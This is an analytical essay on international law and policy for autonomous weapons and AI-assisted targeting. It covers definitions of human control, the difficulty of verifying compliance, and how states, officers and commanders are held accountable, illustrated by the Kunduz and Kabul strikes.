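The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This test concerns intended use, whereas the test in Geneva concerns capability, so some weapons could count as semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the Geneva test. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike.

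"Specific target group" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, or whether the commander would be responsible if the attack were unlawful. The expert group's paragraph 25 has the same problem. It excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation". That explanation distinguishes a formation from a general category such as "any tank", but doesn't settle whether the tanks are still the same group after they scatter.

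### Software that recommends targets

Most of these definitions, including the Pentagon's, do not cover decision-support systems. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, found that the characterisation in an earlier expert group draft would not cover them either. The distinction has a legal basis, since the rules on weapons govern only systems that use force themselves.

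Some participants in the CCW talks have argued that such software raises similar concerns and falls within the group's mandate, which covers emerging technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons. The breadth of paragraph 25 might help them when targeting software passes its choices straight to a drone that attacks, because the software and the drone are then plainly operating together. But if a person approves each target first, a state can argue that a human has intervened and the characterisation no longer applies. Sari notes the worry that a nominal human contribution could take a system outside the characterisation. That worry seems justified here, because the text does not specify how much intervention counts, and an army could escape rules on autonomous weapons by adding a single click to approve each target.

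The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts cover decision support, but in the loosest terms, such as responsible chains of command and software that supports human judgement. IHL also covers it, because those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever software they use.

The gap may grow as armies use AI for more of the work that precedes an attack. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to these agents.

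### Three cases

The differences between the readings are clearest in particular cases. In the first, a crew releases a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, over an area for an hour. In the second, an officer approves a computer-generated list of people to bomb, spending 20 seconds on each name. In the third, a ship's missile-defence gun is set to automatic.

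| What the human must do | Loitering munition | List of names | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the attack afterwards | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Limit the targets, area and duration beforehand | Permitted within those limits | Permitted, since the officer approves each target | Permitted |
| Be satisfied before activation that every possible strike will be lawful | Permitted only where nothing protected is likely to fit the profile | Does not apply, since the weapon does not choose the target | Usually permitted at sea, away from civilian traffic |
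| Examine and approve each target with enough time and information | Prohibited unless the drone consults an operator | Prohibited if 20 seconds is too short | Prohibited |

Lawyers disagree most about loitering munitions. The Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with a library of hostile air-defence systems, dives at a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Humans have decided that those radars are lawful targets, but the drone finds the particular one it attacks. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to that particular object. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. So if humans had to complete every legal assessment before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC itself does not draw that conclusion, and would prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel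 systems and restrict the rest.

A supporter of the ICRC could answer that verifying every object in the area also verifies whichever one the drone picks. For an hour, that might work over a stretch of sea with three known warships, but it would not work over a town, where new vehicles would keep arriving in that time. Sari sees three ways to deal with what happens after launch. The drone can return the decision to an operator, which is slow. It can weigh civilian harm against military advantage itself, but this is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever such a question arises, which makes it less useful.

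The list of names satisfies the most formal requirements and may involve the least thought. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 90 names can personally approve them all in half an hour. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the right one. The officer could hardly do all of this in 20 seconds. A brief final check might be enough if analysts had spent days on each name beforehand, but if the software had done most of the work, the approval might add little more than a signature. None of the phrases specifies how much of the earlier work the officer has to understand. The evidence from Gaza and later wars bears on how quickly officers have approved real targets.

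Missile defence shows why few people want the strictest reading, in which a human approves each shot, to apply everywhere. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980 and adopted by more than twenty other states, can search for, track and engage a target without operator input. Waiting for human approval could let a missile hit the ship. Militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A rule that permits the gun but forbids a weapon from operating for an hour over a town has to take account of targets and surroundings, so it would again need something like the term "context-appropriate".

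### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive above 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives, whereas "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because someone has to decide afterwards what speed was reasonable in the conditions. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they fit unusual cases badly, and new technology can make them outdated.

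Much of IHL consists of standards. Proportionality sets no ratio of civilian harm to military gain, and an attacker must take "feasible" precautions. Defenders of the human responsibility principles can therefore reply that open wording is normal in IHL. Sari goes further, saying that a shallow definition of context-appropriate control would be worse than none because it could mislead the states that later have to work out the details. A definition based on how people and machines divide tasks today would also become outdated quickly.

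Standards can gain specific meaning over time, as the duty to verify targets has through military manuals and court judgments. Norway's manual requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and the American manual lists checking the accuracy and reliability of information as a feasible precaution. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available.

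This reply works better for some terms than for others. A court applying proportionality knows what to compare, even if the judges must do the weighing. Judges also have some basis for assessing "context-appropriate" control, since it is tied to compliance with IHL. But judgments about degree cannot settle whether "responsibility" in principle (b) means control or liability, because somebody has to choose a meaning first.

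Sari expects states to work out what these terms mean by writing their own manuals and technical requirements. That may produce useful detail, but states may reach different answers, and each would be interpreting a standard meant to restrain itself. The American experience is not encouraging, because "appropriate levels" has been Pentagon policy since 2012 and still lacks a formal definition. The department's reviews of individual weapons could build up precedent if it published its reasoning.

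International bodies can discuss cases but not decide them. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes realistic situations in which armies might use autonomous weapons for targeting. Comparing their answers to the same scenarios would at least show where governments disagree. Vestner and Cleobury's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added a new forum on military AI. The CCW parties could define the terms in future talks, but any one of them can block a definition it dislikes.

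No court is responsible for interpreting the Guiding Principles, the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts. A war crimes court could have to decide whether an officer who approved names in 20 seconds did everything feasible to verify them. The ruling would clarify a good deal about how much human judgement the law requires, but it would interpret IHL, not the principles.

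## Whether compliance can be verified

Even if the CCW parties agreed on a precise standard, such as requiring an officer to examine each target long enough to confirm that it is military, other governments would need a way to find out whether officers were following it. None of the international texts provides one, and critics doubt that any text could.

### What an inspector would have to see

Arms control inspectors have mostly looked for objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Other experts could check such a measurement. Fujimoto and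 Benz know of no comparable way to detect in advance what harm an AI system might do.

Human responsibility is harder still to observe, because it depends on how people use the system. An inspector would want to know what the officer saw on the screen, how long the officer looked at it, and whether the officer could have refused without being overruled or punished. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person takes part in every attack without exercising meaningful control. An observer outside the command post could not tell these strikes from ones that somebody had considered for an hour.

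The readings of the principle that are easiest to verify tend to restrict armies least. To check compliance with the loosest reading, an inspector would need only a document naming the officer in charge, while the strictest would require evidence about a person's attention and reasoning. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search are a partial exception, because they do restrict armies and an inspector could compare them with flight records.

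### Why inspecting the weapon does not help much

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) say that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be simple to verify. Inspectors could look for weapons on vehicles that have no room for a crew. But around 40 countries now have armed drones, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024), and they won't give them up soon. Many of these drones could fly the same mission whether a person or a computer chose the targets. If a drone already finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a "go" signal, Gubrud and Altmann think making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software.

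Altmann, a German physicist, expects armies to refuse to let inspectors read their software because they would consider it much too intrusive. Even if an army agreed and the inspector found nothing wrong, the army could upload a different version afterwards. Altmann cites a US government commission on AI, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means to verify it.

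Decision-support software leaves even less to inspect. It can run on ordinary servers, and one headquarters can treat the software's list of targets as leads to investigate while another, using an identical copy, treats it as orders.

Gubrud and Altmann expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, and that a state would find it difficult to hide such testing on a large scale. This would help inspectors enforce a ban. It would be less useful for checking compliance with the human responsibility principles, because they let states develop autonomous weapons openly.

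### Why national reviews do not fill the gap

States already review the legality of new weapons themselves, as Additional Protocol I requires of its parties, but most do not publish the results. The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and they mostly review it before it enters service. They can judge its design, test results and training manual, but not how carefully officers will later use it under pressure. Thorough reviews are also expensive, and presumably some states cannot afford them. Boulanin describes the technical and financial resources they require in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a SIPRI paper.

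The GGE on LAWS left this system largely unchanged in its December 2025 draft. It encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. Under the draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken IHL, so each state would investigate itself.

At a consultation in January 2026, one participant complained that the draft copied part of a provision from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but left out its reporting and transparency obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Separate approaches also make verification harder, because an inspector from one country could not easily hold another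 country's army to a standard if each country had written its own.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A government could in principle let foreign inspectors sit in its command posts, but they would learn a great deal about how it fights. After the 2026 REAIM summit, the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang gave military secrecy as one reason neither China nor the United States signed the final text. According to Jin, as summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, secrecy makes any rule extremely difficult to verify, so each side worries that the other will break its promises.

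Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed a general theory of this problem. They ask why two rivals keep buying weapons when both may end up no safer than before and would be richer if they agreed to stop. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would secretly cheat on an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by admitting enough inspectors to enough places that the other side would notice cheating at once.

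They argue that a deal has to meet two requirements. The inspected state must be transparent enough that the other side has a good chance of catching it cheating. It must also stay secure, meaning that what the inspectors learn does not give the other side too large a military advantage. No deal is possible when inspection thorough enough to meet the first requirement violates the second. In their formal model, states always reach a deal if inspection exposes nothing else of military value.

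Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most dramatic case. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and to a security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

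The INF Treaty negotiations ended more successfully. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two governments agreed after American officials devised a narrower scheme, which gave inspectors access to a single production site and used a sensor to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

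Coe and Vaynman chose their cases partly for variety, so we cannot infer from them how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Domestic politics also matters. According to its New Books Network page, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make deals between rivals possible.

Human responsibility looks hard to verify for two reasons. Spy satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to check what is on an officer's screen, so other states would need the army's cooperation. Inspectors in the room where officers approve targets would also see secrets they were not there to inspect, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. These include how good the army's sensors are, which enemy positions it has found, and perhaps who its informants are.

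A hypothetical example shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating, whether or not it is caught, and loses 40 if it is. If the chance of detection is *p*, the state expects to gain from cheating whenever 10 is more than 40*p*. To remove that expected gain, inspectors need a detection chance of at least 10/40, or 0.25.

Now suppose that inspection costs the inspected state 30*p* in exposed secrets, and that the deal is worth 6 to it. It will accept inspection only if 30*p* is no more than 6, so it tolerates a detection chance of at most 0.20. That is less than the 0.25 that the inspectors need, and there is no deal. If a better method of inspection reduces the cost to 20*p*, the state will tolerate anything up to 0.30, and any level from 0.25 to 0.30 suits both sides. Other changes can also open a window:

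| Change to the original numbers | Detection needed | Detection tolerated | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |
| Inspection costs 20*p* instead of 30*p* | 0.25 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Being caught costs 60 instead of 40 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Cheating gains 6 instead of 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |
| The deal is worth 9 instead of 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Yes |

The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the upper limit comes from the inspecting state. That state will abandon the deal if it learns so much that attacking or building more weapons becomes the better choice.

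Their model also fits the human responsibility principles imperfectly. A state that secretly builds missiles endangers its rival, whereas an army that approves targets carelessly mostly endangers civilians. The rival government may therefore demand less proof of compliance, but it also has less reason to offer anything in return.

### Records that an army cannot quietly change

Gubrud and Altmann suggested checking after a particular attack whether a person controlled it, instead of trying to prove in advance that a weapon cannot act alone. Under their scheme, an army records each attack by a remotely operated weapon and keeps the record itself. The record includes the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the accountable commander.

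A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, then computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. An international organisation collects the hashes and the times of the attacks when it inspects the equipment. A second box on the weapon logs the moment of firing, and the console sends its own code to that box to show that the console and the weapon were in contact. The console's time must be earlier than the weapon's, since otherwise the operator's command could not have caused the shot.

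If someone later suspects that a drone attacked on its own, the organisation asks for the full record and recomputes its hash. A match means nobody has altered the record since the attack. Altmann's 2024 version also allows random checks, and a delay of several months so that the enemy learns nothing useful for the fighting. He suggests signs that would justify a request, such as reactions that seem too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the army could plausibly have had operators for.

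The scheme reduces how much an inspection reveals. The organisation sees the details of only a few old attacks, and a spy who stole its whole database of hashes would learn nothing of value. The state must still trust the organisation with the records it opens. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party can ease the trade-off, but only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that the other's spies have not penetrated it. Iraq had good reason to doubt this.

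The method would expose a forged record or an attack that nobody had ordered, and it could show that an officer had spent only 20 seconds on a target. It would not show whether the officer understood what was on the screen or felt free to refuse, and it would miss most of the work that software had done beforehand. An officer who clicked through 90 names in half an hour would leave 90 authentic records. An army might also use drones without glass boxes, or claim that a missing record was lost in the fighting. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating and develop rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack.

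Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for a ban on autonomous weapons, under which every attack would need a human command. The existing principles allow such weapons, so an army would instead have to record the decision to activate them, including the target profile, the area and the time limit. Investigators could then at least compare those settings with what the commander knew about the place. The traceability requirement might have helped, but according to Human Rights Watch, the expert group dropped it in September. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed it among the provisions that the parties needed to keep.

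States could begin without a treaty. Altmann proposes a voluntary version in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A government accused of an unlawful strike could use this to defend itself. It would prefer to release only the recordings that helped its case, but the intermediary would know from the hashes that others existed.

### Other ways to check

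States might agree to publish their review procedures, since doing so would reveal few military secrets. Outsiders could then see whether a government has a review body, which tests it requires, and who can overrule it. Boulanin argues that closer cooperation would also help states identify best practices and reduce the cost of testing. But a published procedure does not show the result of a particular review or whether anyone followed the procedure.

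Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states give each other photographs and basic specifications of their major weapons. Altmann would extend this data exchange to remotely controlled weapons, with observers at exercises and inspections of bases. Other governments would learn how many such weapons a state has declared and what they look like, and might notice undeclared ones. They would learn little about the software and almost nothing about how officers use it in combat.

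Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 come from general AI research and focus on how developers build systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inspections of military production sites to look for exceptionally powerful new weapons. It rates these inspections as highly feasible within two to four years, but predicts that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy will be serious barriers. Inspectors who knew what to look for might find a factory making a new type of weapon, but the inspection would not show them how an army approves its targets.

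*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on the models, data and code of large-scale AI. States might, for instance, restrict the use of weapons data in training the largest models. Checks on such rules could detect a breach by a big developer, but the report warns that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A small program that recognises tanks would probably escape these checks. The report also notes that whistleblower programmes can help verify many kinds of rules. This may be the most promising idea for the human responsibility principles, since the people who approve targets know how long they looked at each one and what happened to colleagues who refused. But they would risk their careers and possibly prison by speaking out, and one person's account may not be typical.

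Fujimoto and Benz want rival states to agree on which parts of a military AI system they will share for inspection, such as its code, its training data, the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, and its logs. The logs might show what the system recommended and how often its operators disagreed. They also want states to monitor how much computing power each other's armed forces devote to AI. This could detect a large military programme to train AI models, but it would miss small models and careless officers. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and call for research to find out. They admit that decades of talks have failed to produce a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and think military AI will probably be harder to verify.

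These proposals weaken the critics' claim that nobody can check compliance, at least as a claim about what is technically possible. States could verify that a named person ordered an attack, and perhaps how long that person took, without revealing much. They have no way to verify that the person exercised judgement, which is the part of the principles critics care about most.

### Agreements that worked without inspectors

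Defenders can reply that many useful agreements have had little or no verification. Gubrud and Altmann, who want strong verification, list bans on expanding ("dumdum") bullets, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. These agreements contain no measures for checking compliance, yet states regularly respect them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also lacked inspections, and they held down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

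The naval treaties are a weak precedent because other states could check compliance without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary" because nobody could seriously doubt the facts. The bans on bullets and lasers are closer to the human responsibility principles, since outsiders cannot easily see what is in an army's stores. But an army that gives up blinding lasers probably loses little. If the gain from cheating in the example were 1 instead of 10, a detection chance of 0.025 would deter it.

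Without verification, compliance depends mostly on incentives, and for AI-assisted targeting these are mixed. Leaving people out shortens reaction time, which Altmann calls probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons, because a computer can respond in a fraction of a second while communication delay and human thought may take minutes. Against an equally capable enemy, that delay could mean losing the target or one's own weapon.

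Armies do have their own reasons to keep people involved. A mistaken strike wastes a weapon and may kill friendly troops or start an unwanted war. Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might do well to insist on human control of each other's weapons, even if they do not trust the humans. This shared interest is strongest where a mistake could set off a nuclear war. It is much weaker where a hasty approval mainly endangers civilians on the other side, and there a government's behaviour will depend more on what it stands to lose if a breach is discovered.

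## Consequences for breaking the principles

None of the human responsibility principles carries a penalty. An officer who approves 90 people as targets in half an hour, exercising little judgement, is unlikely to face a court if all of them happen to be combatants. Where the texts mention accountability, they refer to existing law. The GGE on LAWS wrote in its December 2025 draft that states and individuals remain accountable "in accordance with applicable international law" and that states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. The group's 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirmed that every internationally wrongful act involving such weapons entails the responsibility of the state.

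The applicable law differs between states. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, as its delegate pointed out in the United Nations transcript. Neither are the United States and Israel. Customary law still binds all three, but they can dispute how much of the Protocol it includes.

Suppose targeting software wrongly lists an apartment building as a weapons store. An officer approves a strike after 20 seconds, and it kills 30 residents. The state, the officer and the officer's commander might each be held responsible for the deaths, but under different rules.

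### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy in this case because soldiers' acts count as acts of their state, even when the soldiers disobey orders. The software doesn't change this, since an officer approved the strike. The strike would still be attributable to the state if an autonomous weapon had picked the building, because soldiers would have activated the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) nonetheless urges governments to clarify whether a machine can ever exercise part of a state's legal powers or only people can.

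A breach is harder to show because attackers have to verify a target only as far as is feasible, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. The officer spent twenty seconds on verification, which suggests that the officer could have done more. State responsibility does not require proof that the state intended to kill the residents. Boulanin and colleagues think it may matter more than criminal law for this reason, and because it covers every breach of IHL, not only the gravest, and includes failures to act.

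AI makes two defences more plausible. A government could say that the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, so the resulting deaths were an accident rather than a breach. Or it could admit the breach and plead force majeure, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible. Some states and lawyers accept that a true accident does not necessarily make a state responsible. But a state cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk of the event, and a government that knew its software sometimes made inexplicable mistakes arguably assumed that risk by using it.

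Some experts want strict liability, under which a state would pay for harm caused by its weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims' families would no longer have to prove what officials should have foreseen, and armies would have a reason to keep unpredictable weapons away from towns.

A state responsible for a breach must end it and make full reparation. The state whose citizens died can demand this, and so can other states, because the basic rules of IHL are owed to the international community as a whole. But it is hard to find a court that can hear the claim. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction in some form. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts that jurisdiction in general, with exceptions. The Geneva Conventions have no clause that sends disputes to the court, but the Genocide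 Convention does, and South Africa used it to sue Israel in 2023. The families of the dead cannot bring a case to the court themselves.

Even when the court has jurisdiction, it is slow. In a case unrelated to AI, the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over its invasion. The judges found in 2005 that Ugandan troops had killed civilians and broken IHL, but did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022.

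### The officer

Criminal law depends much more on what the officer was thinking. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to "wilfully" attack civilians if the attack causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case (2003) that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. ICC judges have generally read their statute more narrowly.

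| The officer's state of mind | War crime under the Galić reading of the Protocol? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to kill the residents | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the building contains only civilians and approves anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Suspects that the software is wrong but does not check | Yes, if the risk was unjustified | Probably not |
| Never considers the possibility, though a careful officer would have | No | No |
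| Checks properly and is still mistaken | No | No |

An officer who trusts the software will usually be in one of the last two rows, because someone who believes that a building is a weapons store does not intend to attack civilians. An officer misled by a human informant would have the same defence, but AI may change how often mistakes take this form. Boulanin and colleagues consider it unlikely that someone would deliberately program an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, and expect unlawful harm to come more often from a failure to take precautions. IHL treaties do not clearly make that failure a war crime. Under the Rome Statute it can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but states that have not put that crime into their own law may have no legal basis for prosecuting.

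Software could also help a prosecutor, because its developers may have measured how often it is wrong. Suppose an officer knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and approves 90 without checking any. The officer should expect about nine mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of none is less than one in 10,000. Under the Rome Statute, knowing that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events" can be enough, and a prosecutor could argue that the officer knew this about the 90 recommendations as a whole. The defence would reply that each approval was a separate decision with a 90 per cent chance of being right. A court that considered the strikes one by one would probably find recklessness at most.

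How governments interpret "wilful" will affect how armies behave. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a narrow reading leaves users free to take risks with systems they do not understand, while a reading that includes recklessness gives them a reason to be careful.

The people who wrote the software are even harder to prosecute. They may have finished it in peacetime, years before the strike, and the Rome Statute covers assisting a crime only if the person acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Suing them is also difficult, at least in the United States. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a defence contractor is immune from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Contractors also owe no duty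 of care to the people the military directs force against. Both exceptions predate military AI. Human Rights Watch doubts that more liability for manufacturers would solve the problem, because operators might take greater risks if they thought somebody else would be blamed.

### The commander

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent, since "should have known" covers a superior who ignored obvious warnings.

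But the subordinate must have committed a crime. If the officer in the example honestly believed the software, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander could still be guilty of a more direct crime, such as ordering officers to approve targets the commander knew were civilian.

Human Rights Watch also considers applying the doctrine to the operator, as the commander of an autonomous weapon. It concludes that this would not work, because an operator often could not foresee what the weapon would do and could not punish it afterwards. This is correct, but it does not show that AI has removed an existing form of liability, since artillery officers are not treated as the commanders of their shells. Courts would judge the operator as the user of a weapon, and the requirement of intent would apply as before.

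When a commander's subordinates are human, AI mostly affects the evidence. A log of complaints about false identifications would help prove what the commander knew. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that commanders might hide misconduct by claiming a technical failure, or that an enemy might cause a real one by feeding a weapon false signals. Investigators would have to distinguish these cases.

Convictions are hard to secure even without such complications. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for murder, rape and pillage by militiamen under his command. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how much a distant commander could do to stop the militiamen.

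### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan give an idea of what follows a mistaken attack when people, not software, choose the target.

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for about half an hour, killing 42 people. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, attributed the attack to human error made worse by failures of equipment and procedure. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing. They had the correct coordinates of a building the Taliban had seized, but after the aircraft moved away to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew then looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed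 that they were on the no-strike list.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command did not consider the attack a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and reprimands to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths. MSF had also asked for an independent inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, which needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and did not get it. The United States made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed.

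An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces, expecting another attack after a bombing at the airport, had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a member of the Islamic State. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war, although video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile hit. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

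No one went to trial in either case, even though the military knew who had made the decisions, and in Kabul they had watched the target for most of a day. Critics therefore cannot blame the software alone if no one is prosecuted after a mistaken AI-assisted strike, since the result might have been the same without it.

Software might have prevented the Kunduz attack by comparing the coordinates with the no-strike list and warning the crew. In Kabul, it might have made the attack more likely if it had labelled Ahmadi's car a threat, because analysts would have had one more reason to believe what they already suspected. Investigators would also have more to explain after a strike that involved such software. The Kunduz investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses about what they had seen and thought, but they could not have questioned a neural network in the same way.

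### Penalties outside the courts

Governments and companies can impose consequences without proving a crime. Most recent examples concern Israel's conduct in Gaza, and none was based on a breach of the human responsibility principles. They give an idea of what other governments and suppliers could do if they decided to enforce the principles.

Bad publicity had some effect after the Kabul strike. The Pentagon first defended the strike, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called "righteous", but admitted the mistake a week after the *New York Times* published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker. Austin then ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the department published it in 2022 and added staff to support it. But the publicity ended no careers, and the reform depended on who was in office. After a change of government, the Pentagon moved in 2025 to close the offices responsible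 for the plan.

Allies can withhold more, including arms. In May 2024 the United States held back a shipment of heavy bombs to discourage an Israeli assault on Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza. Israel went ahead with the operation, and a new American administration released the largest bombs in January 2025. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza, then lifted the restriction in November, after a ceasefire. Israel had other stocks and suppliers during both restrictions.

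Campaigners have also tried to stop exports through the courts. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop sending F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because it found a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of IHL. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that assessing this risk was the government's job and gave it six weeks to reconsider the licence, with exports still suspended in the meantime. In Britain, the High Court rejected a similar challenge in June 2025. The government had suspended some licences but exempted parts for the international F-35 programme, and the judges held that this choice belonged to ministers and Parliament.

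The Dutch case kept parts from going directly to Israel for well over a year, which is more than most prosecutions have achieved. But the claimants relied on binding rules about arms exports and could not have based the same case on the REAIM texts. A targeting program may also be harder to stop at a border than an aircraft part, since a supplier can deliver it over the internet or let the customer use it on a remote server.

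A supplier that delivers its service remotely does have some power, because it can switch the service off. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

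That took about seven weeks, compared with 23 years for the Congolese claim, but the effect was limited. Microsoft acted because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it did not rule on whether anyone had properly reviewed the targets. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere and reportedly planned to use Amazon's servers. Losing a supplier is a serious penalty only if the customer cannot easily replace the supplier. Governments can also refuse such conditions, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic wanted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons.

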